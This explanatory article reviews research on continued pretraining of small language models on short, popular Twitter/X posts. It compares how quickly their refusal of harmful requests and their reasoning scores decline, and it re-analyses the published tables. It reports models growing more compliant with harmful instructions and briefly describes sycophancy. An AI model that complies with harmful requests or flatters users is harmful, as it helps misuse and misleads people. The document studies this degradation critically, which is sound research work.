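# Whether continued training on engagement-optimized text erodes alignment faster than capability

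## What are alignment, capability and engagement-optimized text?

A large language model learns to predict the next word in a text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help build a weapon or admitting a mistake. After release, companies and outside users often train the model further on newer or more specialized text. Some of that text comes from social media, where posts spread because they hold people's attention. Training on such text may erode the behaviour the developer deliberately instilled (alignment) before the model's skill (capability), after it, or at the same time. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They trained four models further on short, popular posts from Twitter/X and found losses in both alignment and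 capability.

### Stages of training

Developers usually build a chat model in three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes raw text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. According to Meta's public page about training data, the usual amount is trillions of tokens, most of them unlabelled. −log p does not measure whether a sentence is true or kind, so training gives a quarrel the same weight as a textbook passage of the same length.

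The second stage, instruction tuning, uses example requests paired with good answers. After pretraining alone, a model may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in raw text. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer. In the third stage, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. This stage usually includes safety training, which adds harmful requests and refusals to the examples. The second and third stages use far less text than pretraining, but they produce most of the conversational behavior that users notice.

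Continual pretraining takes a model that already works and trains it on new raw text, using the same method as the first stage of training. When the text comes from a single field, researchers call this domain-adaptive pretraining, a term the survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses to cover "continual", "continued" and "further" pretraining. In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan and colleagues showed that a second round of pretraining on text from a field improved a model's results on tasks in that field, whether training examples for the task were plentiful or scarce. Later examples in *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) include FinPythia-6.9B, adapted to finance, and EcomGPT-CT, adapted to online commerce. *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (2024) presents the method as needing less computing than training from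 scratch, which is a large part of its appeal.

Continued training is known to cause forgetting. Each update that fits the new text can disturb what the model learned from the old, and the risk to general knowledge grows with the number of updates. Lawyer Llama's developers therefore mixed general text back in when training their legal model. This protects knowledge but has no obvious benefit for refusals, because raw general text contains very few of them. When someone continues pretraining a chat model, the raw text comes after the safety training, so the model's most recent training data contains no requests to decline and no user to be honest with. All four models in the Twitter/X work had been instruction-tuned before they were trained on tweets, and the researchers gave them another short round of instruction tuning afterwards.

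### Engagement-optimized text

Engagement-optimized text is text that people write, or that a platform or a developer ranks or selects, because it draws likes, shares, replies or attention. The ranking is the easiest part to inspect, since Twitter released much of its code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs how it worked. For each visit to the "For You" feed the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A model then predicted, for every candidate, the probability that this user would reply, repost, like, open the author's profile, watch the video or react negatively. The system combined the predictions in a weighted sum:

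score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the probability of one kind of reaction and each w the weight the platform puts on it. The weights were far from equal. A predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. At that ratio a post with a 1% chance of a reply gained as much from it as from a 27% chance of a like. X has since changed the balance: the weights it published in August 2026 cut the figure for replies from 13.5 to 5.0.

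*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms rank this way because they sell attention to advertisers. "Keep users entertained" is too vague a goal for choosing between two posts, so platforms compare a number, such as the predicted chance that a user will click on each one.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines how engagement ranking changes the text people see, using data from 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, so that the choice of whom to follow could not alone explain a difference. Participants then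 judged all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisanship and hostility to the other political side, by 0.24 each. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. GPT-4 labelled the same tweets with qualitatively similar results, which makes it less likely that the participants' own politics produced the pattern. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the audit covered about two weeks under a version of the ranking that X has since replaced. The results still give good reason to expect that text favoured by an engagement ranking differs in tone from other text by the same people.

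People in the audit were also asked whether they wanted to see such tweets. Overall, they rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. People had reacted to things they would rather not have been shown, which is one reason to distinguish three kinds of text that often share a name.

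Popular text is text that many people reacted to, so it can be selected by counting reactions without reading it. Low-quality text is text that a reader judges to be sensational, shallow or misleading, however few people saw it. Xing and colleagues built a training set on each principle. Their engagement selection (M1 in the paper) took posts that were both short and very popular, while their quality selection (M2) took posts that GPT-4o-mini had read and classed as junk. The quality label correlated with the engagement signals at 0.36 or less. A sentiment classifier gave the short, popular posts an average negativity of 0.175, against 0.058 for long posts that had drawn no reaction. In the quality selection, the junk posts were less negative than the good ones (0.199 against 0.254), because the good posts included much long, gloomy political commentary. A finding about popular text therefore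 does not necessarily apply to low-quality text, or vice versa.

Text produced by optimizing for approval differs from both in how it is made. People write popular posts for many reasons, and engagement is counted only afterwards. When text is optimized for approval, the audience's reactions shape the writing itself, as when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. For example, X tells users of Grok, the chatbot on its platform, that it may train on conversations they mark with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The typical fault of such text is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

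A post can attract attention without approval. Epstein and colleagues compared the values X users said they held with the values expressed in the posts they reacted to. For reposts, the average correlation was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans. For replies, it was −0.07 and 0.06. People repost what they agree with and often reply to object. The reply figures come from few cases, since the personal records held 961 reactions and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. The popularity count that Xing and colleagues used adds likes, reposts, replies and quotes together, so a post can enter their popular set because people admired it or because they hated it. Training a model on that set therefore does not train it to please people.

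These categories overlap. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking rewards some kinds of post over others and so changes what people write. An author who has learned which posts spread is already optimizing for engagement while writing.

### Alignment and capability as measured behaviours

"Alignment" and "capability" often have broader meanings elsewhere. Here, alignment means the measurable behaviours that a developer deliberately trains into a model: refusing harmful requests, being honest, not flattering users, and keeping a stable, benign character. Capability means the best a model can do on tasks such as reasoning through a problem or finding facts in a long text. Neither definition depends on what a model wants or understands.

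Five tests come up repeatedly, and two of them, ARC and RULER, measure capability. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Testers can ask for the answer alone or tell the model to think step by step first. RULER consists of 13 tasks in which the model must retrieve, collect or trace facts hidden in long artificial texts full of distractions.

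AdvBench is a list of harmful instructions. HH-RLHF is a larger collection of conversations, from which Xing and colleagues used only the attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers. For both, a second model (GPT-4o) rates how far each answer complies with the request, and the researchers rescale the ratings to a risk score of up to 100, where higher means less safe. In TRAIT, the model chooses what to do in concrete situations. Its answers are scored on the five broad personality traits, such as agreeableness, and three darker ones: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, the habit of manipulating others. None of the five tests directly measures honesty or flattery, so evidence on those has to come from other work.

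Alignment and capability are hard to separate in instruction-following. Each of these tests gives the model an instruction, so a model that no longer follows instructions reliably will do badly on tasks it can still perform. Xing and colleagues observed this in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Its RULER score fell from 91.3 to 29.6 after continual pretraining on short, popular tweets, then rose to 71.8 after instruction tuning on 5,000 general examples. Those examples were not practice for RULER, so the model must have kept much of the skill even when its score fell. On the harder ARC questions, the same tuning recovered only about 4 points of a 17-point loss, which looks more like a real loss of ability.

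Safety scores have the same weakness, because refusing is also a trained way of responding to a request. A model that has slipped back towards merely continuing text may carry on from a harmful instruction it would once have declined, which raises its risk score even though only its conversational habits have changed. A model too damaged to write a usable answer may also look safer than it is, because the judge will find little to mark as compliance.

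### Social media text in training data

Several large companies state that they train on social media text. X tells users that it may share public posts, and data about them "such as engagement and reposts", with xAI, the developer of Grok, to train its models, though users can opt out. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that Elon Musk, who controls both businesses, has also invited people to reply to a post with "divisive facts" for Grok's training. Meta lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among its sources, adds new data on a rolling basis, and says its processing may include removing low-quality content. Google says in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that access to Reddit's data helps it "display, train on, and otherwise use" what people post there. In July, *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (International Business Times, 2026) relayed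 reports that Reddit would not extend that arrangement, and in August, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Reddit had announced no new data licences.

X, Meta and Google do not say in these statements what share of their training data is such text, or at which stage of training it enters. Xing and colleagues calculate that social and user-generated text makes up about 17% of the effective mixture of The Pile, an open training corpus of 825 gibibytes. They caution that this figure is not an estimate for companies' private corpora. It is also not an estimate of engagement-optimized text, because much user-generated text draws little engagement. In the Twitter/X collection they drew on, under 3% of posts had more than 500 reactions, and 43% had none. A developer who scrapes a platform at random gets mostly text that hardly anyone noticed. X has the data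 to select posts by popularity instead, which would produce a different sample.

### Which loss comes first, which lasts, which can be repaired

A model's weights change only when it is trained, so "faster" has to be measured by exposure to the new text rather than by time. Exposure is usually measured as the amount of new text, the number of passes over it, or the share of junk in the mixture. With any of these measures, one can ask whether alignment declines before capability, for example whether refusals weaken at a level of exposure that leaves reasoning and retrieval intact. The sizes of the two losses are hard to compare, because ten points of accuracy on science questions and ten points on a judge's risk scale don't represent equal amounts of damage.

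Which loss lasts longer is a separate question from which happens faster. A model doesn't recover without further training, so the persistence of a loss can only be measured against some later training, such as a fixed quantity of clean text or ordinary instruction examples. Repair goes further, because a developer trains the model specifically to restore the lost behaviour. The relevant measures are then whether the behaviour returns in full, how much training that takes, and whether the behaviour survives further training on raw text.

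## What happened to models trained further on popular tweets?

Xing and colleagues started with one million public Twitter/X posts, each stored with its counts of likes, reposts, replies and quotes. They kept only English posts in plain ASCII characters, which leaves out emoji and accented letters, and measured length with the tokenizer of Llama 3 8B Instruct. From these posts they built two pairs of training sets, each with a junk set and a control set. They trained four chat models on these sets and compared the results.

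### Choosing the junk and the control text

Under engagement selection, a post counted as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity (the total of those counts) above 500. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and a popularity of 500 or less. The researchers used both length and popularity because they thought neither was enough alone. A badly written post can spread because its author is famous, and a short post can be too empty to hold anyone's attention. But because junk and control posts differ in both length and popularity, a gap between the models trained on them can't be attributed to either one alone.

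The control posts totalled only 1.22 million tokens, so the researchers sampled the junk posts down to the same total, which equalised the amount of training. But junk posts are less than a third as long as control posts, so the junk set contains more than three times as many, and its text changes author and topic every line or two.

Repetition is an unlikely cause of any damage, because about 5% of the junk posts were exact duplicates, compared with 14% of the control posts. The junk didn't have a poorer vocabulary either, as distinct tokens made up between 3.3% and 3.8% of the text in every mixture.

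For quality selection, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given definitions of junk and high-quality posts. Junk included conspiracy theories, unsupported claims, clickbait, spam, misinformation and posts that flaunt exotic holidays or perfect relationships. It also included very brief posts without context, so length plays some part in this definition too. High-quality posts had to be accurate, thoughtful or educational. Each set again came to 1.22 million tokens.

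Three annotators labelled a sample of tweets using the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini and agreed with it on 76%. Xing and colleagues published counts for 141 posts. Random labelling in the same proportions would have produced about 53% agreement, so the model's labels are informative but noisy. Of the 53 posts that the model labelled junk, the annotators considered 16 good. Mislabelled posts make the two sets more alike, which may be one reason why selecting tweets by quality had smaller effects.

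The paper dates the collection of the posts to 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the control set because Twitter limited posts to 140 characters at the time, and ordinary English of that length is far shorter than 100 tokens.

### The training recipe

The four models were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. All four are small by current standards.

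The researchers first continued pretraining each model on the tweets for three passes (epochs), training all of its weights. This came to about 3.7 million tokens, less than four millionths of a one-trillion-token pretraining run. They then trained each model for three epochs on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers from Stanford.

The researchers gave the same Alpaca round to the baseline models, which had not been trained on the tweets. This was sensible because Alpaca tuning seems to lower some scores by itself. On ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC questions, Llama 3 8B scored 53.2 in a table that lists the original model and 47.5 in the table that lists it after the Alpaca round. Without that adjustment, a reader could wrongly attribute this drop of nearly 6 points to the tweets.

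Most of the damage to Llama came in the first pass. After one pass over the popular tweets, its RULER score was 72.3, against 91.7 for the model trained on control text. After three passes, the scores were 71.0 and 89.7. The gap on ARC-Challenge grew only a little, from 3.3 points to 4.6, so overfitting to repeated text can't explain the main result.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a larger effect than the choice of text, though junk did more harm than control text at all three rates tested. The researchers normally used a rate of 10⁻⁵. At ten times that rate, Llama's RULER score fell to 40.3 after control text and 11.6 after junk. At a tenth of it, the scores were 91.9 and 87.6. Llama scored far lower after control text at the highest rate than after junk at the normal rate. The lowest rate did less damage partly because the model learned less from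 the new text. Its average prediction error on that text fell from 4.57 to 3.03, compared with 2.20 at the highest rate.

### Losses in reasoning and retrieval

The table gives the results for engagement selection. "Start" is the model after Alpaca tuning alone, "control" is the model trained on long posts with a popularity of 500 or less, and "junk" is the model trained only on short, popular posts. The ARC columns show accuracy with a prompt to think step by step.

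| Model | ARC-Challenge: start | control | junk | RULER: start | control | junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

Every model scored lower on ARC-Challenge and RULER after training on junk than after training on control text, but the gap varied widely. Llama scored 14.9 points lower on ARC-Challenge and 18.7 lower on RULER. Qwen2.5 7B, which is almost the same size, scored 4.5 and 4.3 points lower, and Qwen3 4B scored 3.9 and less than one point lower. The paper's best-known figures come from Llama, which Xing and colleagues call the most sensitive of the four models. They suggest that the models' original pretraining explains the variation, but they did not test this.

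The losses didn't consistently follow model size either. The smallest model lost the most on RULER, at 20.2 points, but the 4B model lost less than either of the larger ones. On ARC-Challenge, the 0.5B model's score could not fall much, since guessing among four answers gives about 25%.

After junk training, Llama could still look up an isolated fact but was much worse at keeping several related items apart. RULER's simplest tasks hide one fact in a text of about 4,000 tokens, and Llama still found it at least 97% of the time. When the text contained several similar facts, accuracy on the hardest version was 35.6 after junk training, compared with 96.2 after control text. The largest drop, from 86.3 to 22.4, was in variable tracking, where the model must follow a chain of assignments to find every variable that holds a given value.

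In this experiment, training on tweets classified as junk by their content did less harm than training on tweets chosen for popularity and brevity. On ARC-Challenge with reasoning, Llama scored 76.6 after training on tweets that GPT-4o-mini classified as good and 67.7 after training on those it classified as junk. On RULER, the scores were 93.8 and 86.2. Among the Qwen models, the largest gap between the two groups on either test was 3.1 points.

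One result in the full tables doesn't fit a steady decline. When Qwen3 4B had to answer the easier ARC questions without reasoning, its accuracy was 75.0 after training on control text and 51.7 after training on junk, the largest drop of any model on that test. But it scored 77.2 after training on a mixture with 80% junk. If junk had really eroded the model's science knowledge, replacing a fifth of the junk tweets probably wouldn't have prevented the loss, so the drop more likely reflects an unstable way of answering or an unlucky training run. The paper gives only one score for each condition, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

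The researchers also trained Llama 3 70B Instruct on the popular tweets to see whether a much larger model would avoid the same decline. Its accuracy fell from 82.4 to 80.1 on the easier ARC questions and from 57.8 to 52.7 on ARC-Challenge. The 5.1-point drop on ARC-Challenge is close to the 5.9 points that the 8B model lost on the same questions when answering directly.

The 70B test, however, did not include a model trained on control text, so some of the loss may come from further training of any kind. In the 8B model, training on control text alone accounted for 1.3 of the 5.9 points. The 70B model also wasn't tested on RULER or safety, so the result gives a reason to doubt that size protects a model's reasoning but doesn't show whether size protects its refusals.

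### What four models can support

To combine the models into one figure per test, Xing and colleagues used Hedges' g, a measure of the difference between two groups relative to the spread within them. Here the groups are the four control-trained models and the four junk-trained ones:

g = J × (control mean − junk mean) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the models' scores, pooled across the two groups, and J is a correction for small samples. With eight scores in all, J is about 0.87. The researchers treated values above 0.3 as non-trivial and reported that both kinds of junk exceeded this on reasoning and long-context tasks.

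On RULER, the control scores in the table average 86.1 and the junk scores 75.1, a difference of 11.0 points. With a pooled standard deviation of about 17.1, the effect size g is 0.56. On ARC-Challenge with reasoning, the difference is 7.5 points and the standard deviation is 24.9, so g is only about 0.26. That is slightly below the researchers' threshold, although all four models did worse. Without reasoning, the average loss was smaller, at 4.3 points, but g was larger, at 0.48.

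The odd ordering arises because s measures how much the models differ from one another, and their scores on the reasoning test ranged from 38 to 90 before any training on junk. Adding a very weak or very strong model to the set would shrink g even if that model lost as much as the others. Hedges' g is therefore a poor measure of damage here, and comparing each model with its own control is more informative.

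That comparison is also limited because it covers only four models. If junk and control text were equally harmful, all four would still do worse on junk by chance one time in sixteen. Three of the four also come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so together they are weaker evidence than four unrelated models would be. The researchers calculated error bars by resampling the four models a thousand times, but resampling adds no information about models they didn't test.

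The evidence about Llama 3 8B itself is stronger. A loss of 14.9 points on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 test questions means about 175 fewer correct answers, far more than chance variation in the choice of questions would produce. Popular tweets clearly did this model more harm than the control posts. It is much less certain how much a different model would lose, and one model in the table lost almost nothing on RULER.

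### Answers without reasoning

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's failed answers on ARC-Challenge into five types of error. They call three of these thought-skipping. In "No Thinking", the answer contains no reasoning, despite the instruction to think step by step. In "No Plan", there is some reasoning but no breakdown of the problem. In "Skipping Steps", the answer sets out a plan but leaves part of it undone. For example, the plan may be to list candidate elements and then compare their weights, but the answer gives one straight after the list. The other two types are wrong logic and factual error.

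No Thinking appeared in 84% of the junk-trained model's failures and in over 70% of every other model's, including the one that had seen no tweets. Llama already usually failed by answering without reasoning, and junk training made this much more common. The junk-trained model got 501 questions wrong, about 420 of them without reasoning, while the starting model got only about 267 wrong in total.

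To test whether the model had simply learned to write short answers from short tweets, the researchers trained another copy of Llama on posts under 30 tokens without selecting for popularity. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, against 57.3% for the copy trained on short and popular posts. No Thinking made up 29.8% of its failures, compared with 74.8% for the other copy, so brevity alone doesn't account for the full effect. The 74.8% figure differs from the 84% reported earlier for the same model, possibly because the earlier count allowed several labels per answer, while the shares here add up to 100%.

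The short-text model failed differently from the model trained on popular posts. Reasoning without a plan made up 35.9% of its errors, and factual mistakes made up 33.3%. Factual mistakes made up only 11.8% of the popular-post model's errors, but this does not mean it was better informed. GPT-4o-mini could only find a factual mistake in an answer that contained some reasoning, and most of the popular-post model's failures contained none.

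No Thinking was less than half as common after training on short posts as in the starting model. If short text teaches short answers, it should have been at least as common. Either the labels were applied differently in the two counts, or training on short posts changed Llama's answers in a way that the researchers' account doesn't cover. It is safer to conclude that popular posts had an additional effect than to treat 29.8% and 74.8% as an exact measure of it.

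Missing reasoning probably explains much of Llama's loss on ARC-Challenge, but not all of it. When the prompt asked for only an answer, accuracy was still lower after junk text (41.6) than after control text (46.2). That 4.6-point gap is about a third of the 14.9 points lost when the prompt asked for reasoning. The rest could come from a weakened habit rather than lost knowledge, because models learn to work through problems on request partly in the training after pretraining, where developers also teach them refusals. Part of the experiment's largest capability loss may therefore be damage to trained behaviour, which makes the comparison with safety less clear-cut than the test names suggest.

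### Added caveats and a contested metaphor

In the first version of the paper, Xing and colleagues called data quality "a causal driver of LLM capability decay" and thought-skipping "the primary lesion". The 2026 Conference on Language Modeling has since accepted the work, and both phrases remain in the revised abstract. The researchers are more cautious in the appendices, where they write that the results don't show the same degradation for all social media and that the experiment doesn't simulate training a model from scratch on the wider web. They also say only that the junk posts' greater anger and negativity may have contributed to the changes in the models.

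The revised paper also reports two different values for its headline result. In the abstract, as in the first version, Llama's accuracy on ARC-Challenge with reasoning falls from 74.9 to 57.2, a loss of 17.7 points. In the appendix's full results, it falls from 72.1 to 57.2, a loss of 14.9 points. Only the control model's score differs. The loss is large either way, but its size is uncertain by almost 3 points.

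One appendix describes the experiment in stronger terms than the rest, as a "rigorous, causal proof-of-concept". For Llama 3 8B, that is defensible in a limited sense, because the models received the same amount of training by the same method, so a large gap between them most likely comes from the text. Calling the cause "data quality" is harder to defend, because text selected for engagement, without any judgment of its quality, did more damage than text selected on quality.

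The phrase "brain rot" also implies more than the experiment measured. *Metaphor of the Month! Brain Rot* (2025) quotes Oxford's definition as the "supposed deterioration of a person's mental or intellectual state" from consuming trivial material. Even in people, the extent of the harm is disputed. Science News Explores' *Got brain rot?* cites some experts who warn of damage to memory and attention, and others who consider the effects weak.

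*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a broader objection to human-centred terms in research on language models. The overview cites Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that phrases such as "the model's reasoning" have led even experts to overestimate AI systems and pursue questionable lines of research. It also warns that such framing can narrow the approaches researchers consider.

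The term "brain rot" could mislead readers into applying an explanation about people to models. It suggests that trivial content wears down a model's attention, as some psychologists believe it does in heavy users of social media. Xing and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and they leave open how popular tweets change what a model learns. Texas A&M's press release about the work, *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026), nevertheless states that models trained on frivolous content "can get brain rot like humans do".

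## In that experiment, did safety fall before reasoning?

The scores in the revised paper suggest that safety fell before reasoning in Llama 3 8B. The model's AdvBench risk had reached its highest level when half of the training text was short, popular tweets, but most of the loss in step-by-step reasoning came at higher shares. However, the paper's first version gives a different order, and the order differs among the three Qwen models. Xing and colleagues did not set out to compare how fast safety and reasoning declined, so the comparisons below are new calculations from their published scores.

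### Comparing risk points with accuracy points

A point on ARC means one more question in a hundred answered correctly, whereas a point of risk is a change in the average rating given by a judge, GPT-4o. Its ratings ran from 1 to 5 before Xing and colleagues rescaled them, probably by multiplying by 20, since nearly all the published risk scores are multiples of 0.2. If so, a model that refuses everything scores 20 rather than 0, and Llama's starting score of 61.4 on AdvBench means an average rating of about 3.1 out of 5.

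The simplest comparison is the change from the Alpaca-tuned starting model. The table gives that change for training on short, popular posts alone.

| Model | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 to 88.8 | 57.2 to 70.8 | −20.0 | −22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 to 44.4 | 53.2 to 61.8 | −4.6 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 to 88.0 | 63.0 to 70.0 | −11.9 | −29.2 |
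| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 to 46.4 | 40.2 to 53.8 | −3.5 | −1.7 |

Dividing each change by the range of its test gives a rough common scale. The range is 80 points for risk, about 75 for ARC (because guessing earns 25) and 100 for RULER. On that scale, Llama's AdvBench risk moved by 34%, its reasoning by 27% and its RULER score by 23%, and these figures are too close to show which changed most. Qwen2.5 7B changed little on any test. The smallest model lost slightly more on RULER (29%) than on AdvBench (26%). Only Qwen3 4B changed clearly more on safety, moving 29% on AdvBench, compared with 5% on reasoning and 2% on RULER.

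These figures compare the sizes of the losses at the end of training. To ask which loss came earlier, one can use the mixtures of junk and control text and calculate how much of the final gap had appeared at each junk ratio:

share at ratio r = (score at r − score at 0%) / (score at 100% − score at 0%)

The units cancel, so the share for a risk score can be compared with the share for an accuracy score. A share of 50% at half junk means damage grew in proportion to the junk, and a higher share means it came early. The share becomes unreliable when the final gap is small, because a point or two of chance variation can then change it a lot.

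### Llama at 20% and 50% junk

Llama's scores at 20% junk were almost the same as at 0%. Its scores on RULER (89.7) and ARC-Challenge without reasoning (46.2) did not change.

At 50% junk, AdvBench risk had risen from 68.0 to 89.0, slightly above the 88.8 reached on junk alone, which put it at 101% of its final change. HH-RLHF had reached 62% of its final change and RULER 52%. ARC-Challenge with reasoning had reached only 19%, a loss of about 3 of the 14.9 points it lost on junk alone. Most of the fall in reasoning therefore came between 50% and 100% junk, after AdvBench risk had stopped rising.

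The split between alignment and capability is less tidy than the two extremes suggest. ARC-Challenge without reasoning had reached 61% of its gap, almost the same as HH-RLHF. But that gap is only 4.6 points, so 61% of it is about 33 of the 1,172 questions, and chance could account for a good part of that. RULER and HH-RLHF are also too close to rank. The revised scores support the claim that compliance with plainly harmful instructions rose early and the habit of working through a problem failed late, which is narrower than "safety before capability."

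Quality selection, in which GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets by content, gives some independent support for safety falling first. On HH-RLHF, Llama's risk rose from 61.8 with only good tweets to 65.8 at 20% junk, which is 48% of the total rise. It stayed there at 50%, then reached 68.8 at 80% and 70.2 at 100%. Reasoning was 76.6 with no junk and 77.6 at 80%, and declined only at 100%, to 67.7. RULER had lost less than a point by 80%. Keeping 20% good tweets in the mixture was enough to protect reasoning and retrieval, but it did much less to limit the risk in answers to hostile prompts.

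The first version of the paper complicates these findings. It reports the same scores for Llama trained only on popular tweets, but different ones for the control text and the mixtures. AdvBench risk was 77.6, 91.6, 80.2, 88.6 and 88.8 at junk ratios of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. At 50% junk, 23% of the total change in AdvBench risk had occurred, the same share as for RULER, compared with 38% for reasoning. HH-RLHF risk at 50% junk was 45.8, well below the starting model's 57.2, so training on that mixture appeared to have made Llama safer on that test. In that version, Xing and colleagues described the effect of dose on safety as "fluctuating".

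In both versions, reasoning and RULER scores fall fairly steadily as junk increases. The safety scores change differently in the two versions, and the claim about order depends on those scores. The revised figures should get more weight because they replaced the earlier ones, but the result reversed between two versions of the same experiment, so it needs to be repeated before anyone builds on it.

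### Refusals lost on good tweets, reasoning lost on popular ones

Safety and capability diverged most clearly when Llama was trained on no junk, only tweets that GPT-4o-mini had classed as high quality. Its reasoning and retrieval scores barely changed, but its AdvBench risk rose by 22.4 points.

| Model | AdvBench risk: start | good tweets | ARC-Challenge with reasoning: start | good tweets | RULER: start | good tweets |
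|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 30.8 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 74.4 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 33.8 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

Qwen3 4B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with risk up by 10.6 points and both capability scores slightly better. The smallest model, at 0.5B, got slightly worse on every measure. For Qwen2.5 7B, risk fell by 7 points. On HH-RLHF, each model's risk moved in the same direction but by less. It rose by 4.6 points for Llama, 8.4 for Qwen3 4B and 2.2 for the 0.5B model, and fell by 3.2 for Qwen2.5 7B.

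So a model can lose refusals while its measured capability stays intact, at least in two of the four cases. But GPT-4o-mini had judged the text responsible to be accurate and thoughtful. Replacing all of that text with junk barely changed Llama's AdvBench score (84.4 against 83.8), but lowered its reasoning score by 8.9 points. For this pair of training sets, then, Llama's AdvBench result worsened with either kind of tweet, so the added effect of junk was larger on reasoning than on safety.

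The researchers also tested popularity and length separately. In one pair of training sets, they compared posts with more than 500 reactions to posts with none, without selecting for length. In another, they compared posts under 30 tokens to posts over 100, ignoring popularity.

Brevity weakened refusals much more than popularity did. Llama's AdvBench risk was 89.8 after training on short posts and 61.2 after long ones, a difference of 28.6 points. It was 71.2 after popular posts and 64.8 after ignored ones, a difference of 6.4. Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning, lowering ARC-Challenge scores by 16.6 points, while brevity lowered them by 10.

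This weakens the case that engagement-optimized text erodes alignment first. Popularity is the part of the junk definition that measures engagement, and when the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, reasoning fell a long way and AdvBench risk rose only a little. The early rise in risk under the combined definition may be due more to the posts' shortness than to their popularity. These are single training runs on one model, but the differences of 28.6 and 16.6 points are among the larger ones in the paper.

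### Three Qwen models, three patterns

Qwen2.5 7B's results are the hardest to explain as gradual erosion. Under engagement selection, its AdvBench risk was 61 at 80% junk and 44.4 at 100%. The score at 80% was also high in the first version, at 58.4. The lower score at 100% can't be because the model was too damaged to write a usable answer, since the model trained on 100% junk still got 83.5% of the ARC-Challenge questions right. Either mixing some control text into the junk made the model more compliant than pure junk did, for which there is no obvious reason, or the score varies widely from run to run.

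On HH-RLHF, the same model looks more like Llama. In the first version's scores, its risk rose from 55.2 with control text to 64.0 at half junk and was 61.8 at the end, so the whole increase had occurred by the midpoint. By then, reasoning had fallen by 24% of its eventual loss and RULER by 3% of its own.

For the 0.5B model, the answer depends on which capability test is used. In the first version's scores, when half the training data was junk, AdvBench had reached 85% of its final gap and RULER 29%, which would mean safety fell first. But at 20% junk, reasoning had already reached 81% of its final gap and AdvBench only 38%, which would mean reasoning fell first. However, the reasoning figure was lower at half junk (66%), the full reasoning gap is only 5.9 points, and the model was already close to guessing.

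From start to finish, Qwen3 4B shows the greatest imbalance between safety and reasoning losses, but its safety has no visible relation to the junk ratio. In the first version, its AdvBench risk was 40.8 with control text, 52.8 at 20% junk, 39.4 at both 50% and 80%, and 46.4 at 100%. Most of the rise from the starting score of 23.2 therefore occurred even with control text. When tweets were selected by quality, risk was lower after training on junk (26.2) than on good tweets (33.8). Continued training on tweets clearly weakened this model's refusals more than its reasoning, but the choice of tweets seems to have mattered much less.

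### A starting model that had already lost refusals

All these comparisons start from models that had already been through the Alpaca round. That is a fair baseline for capability, but it gives an incomplete picture of safety, because Llama's starting score of 61.4 was already far from that of a model that reliably refuses.

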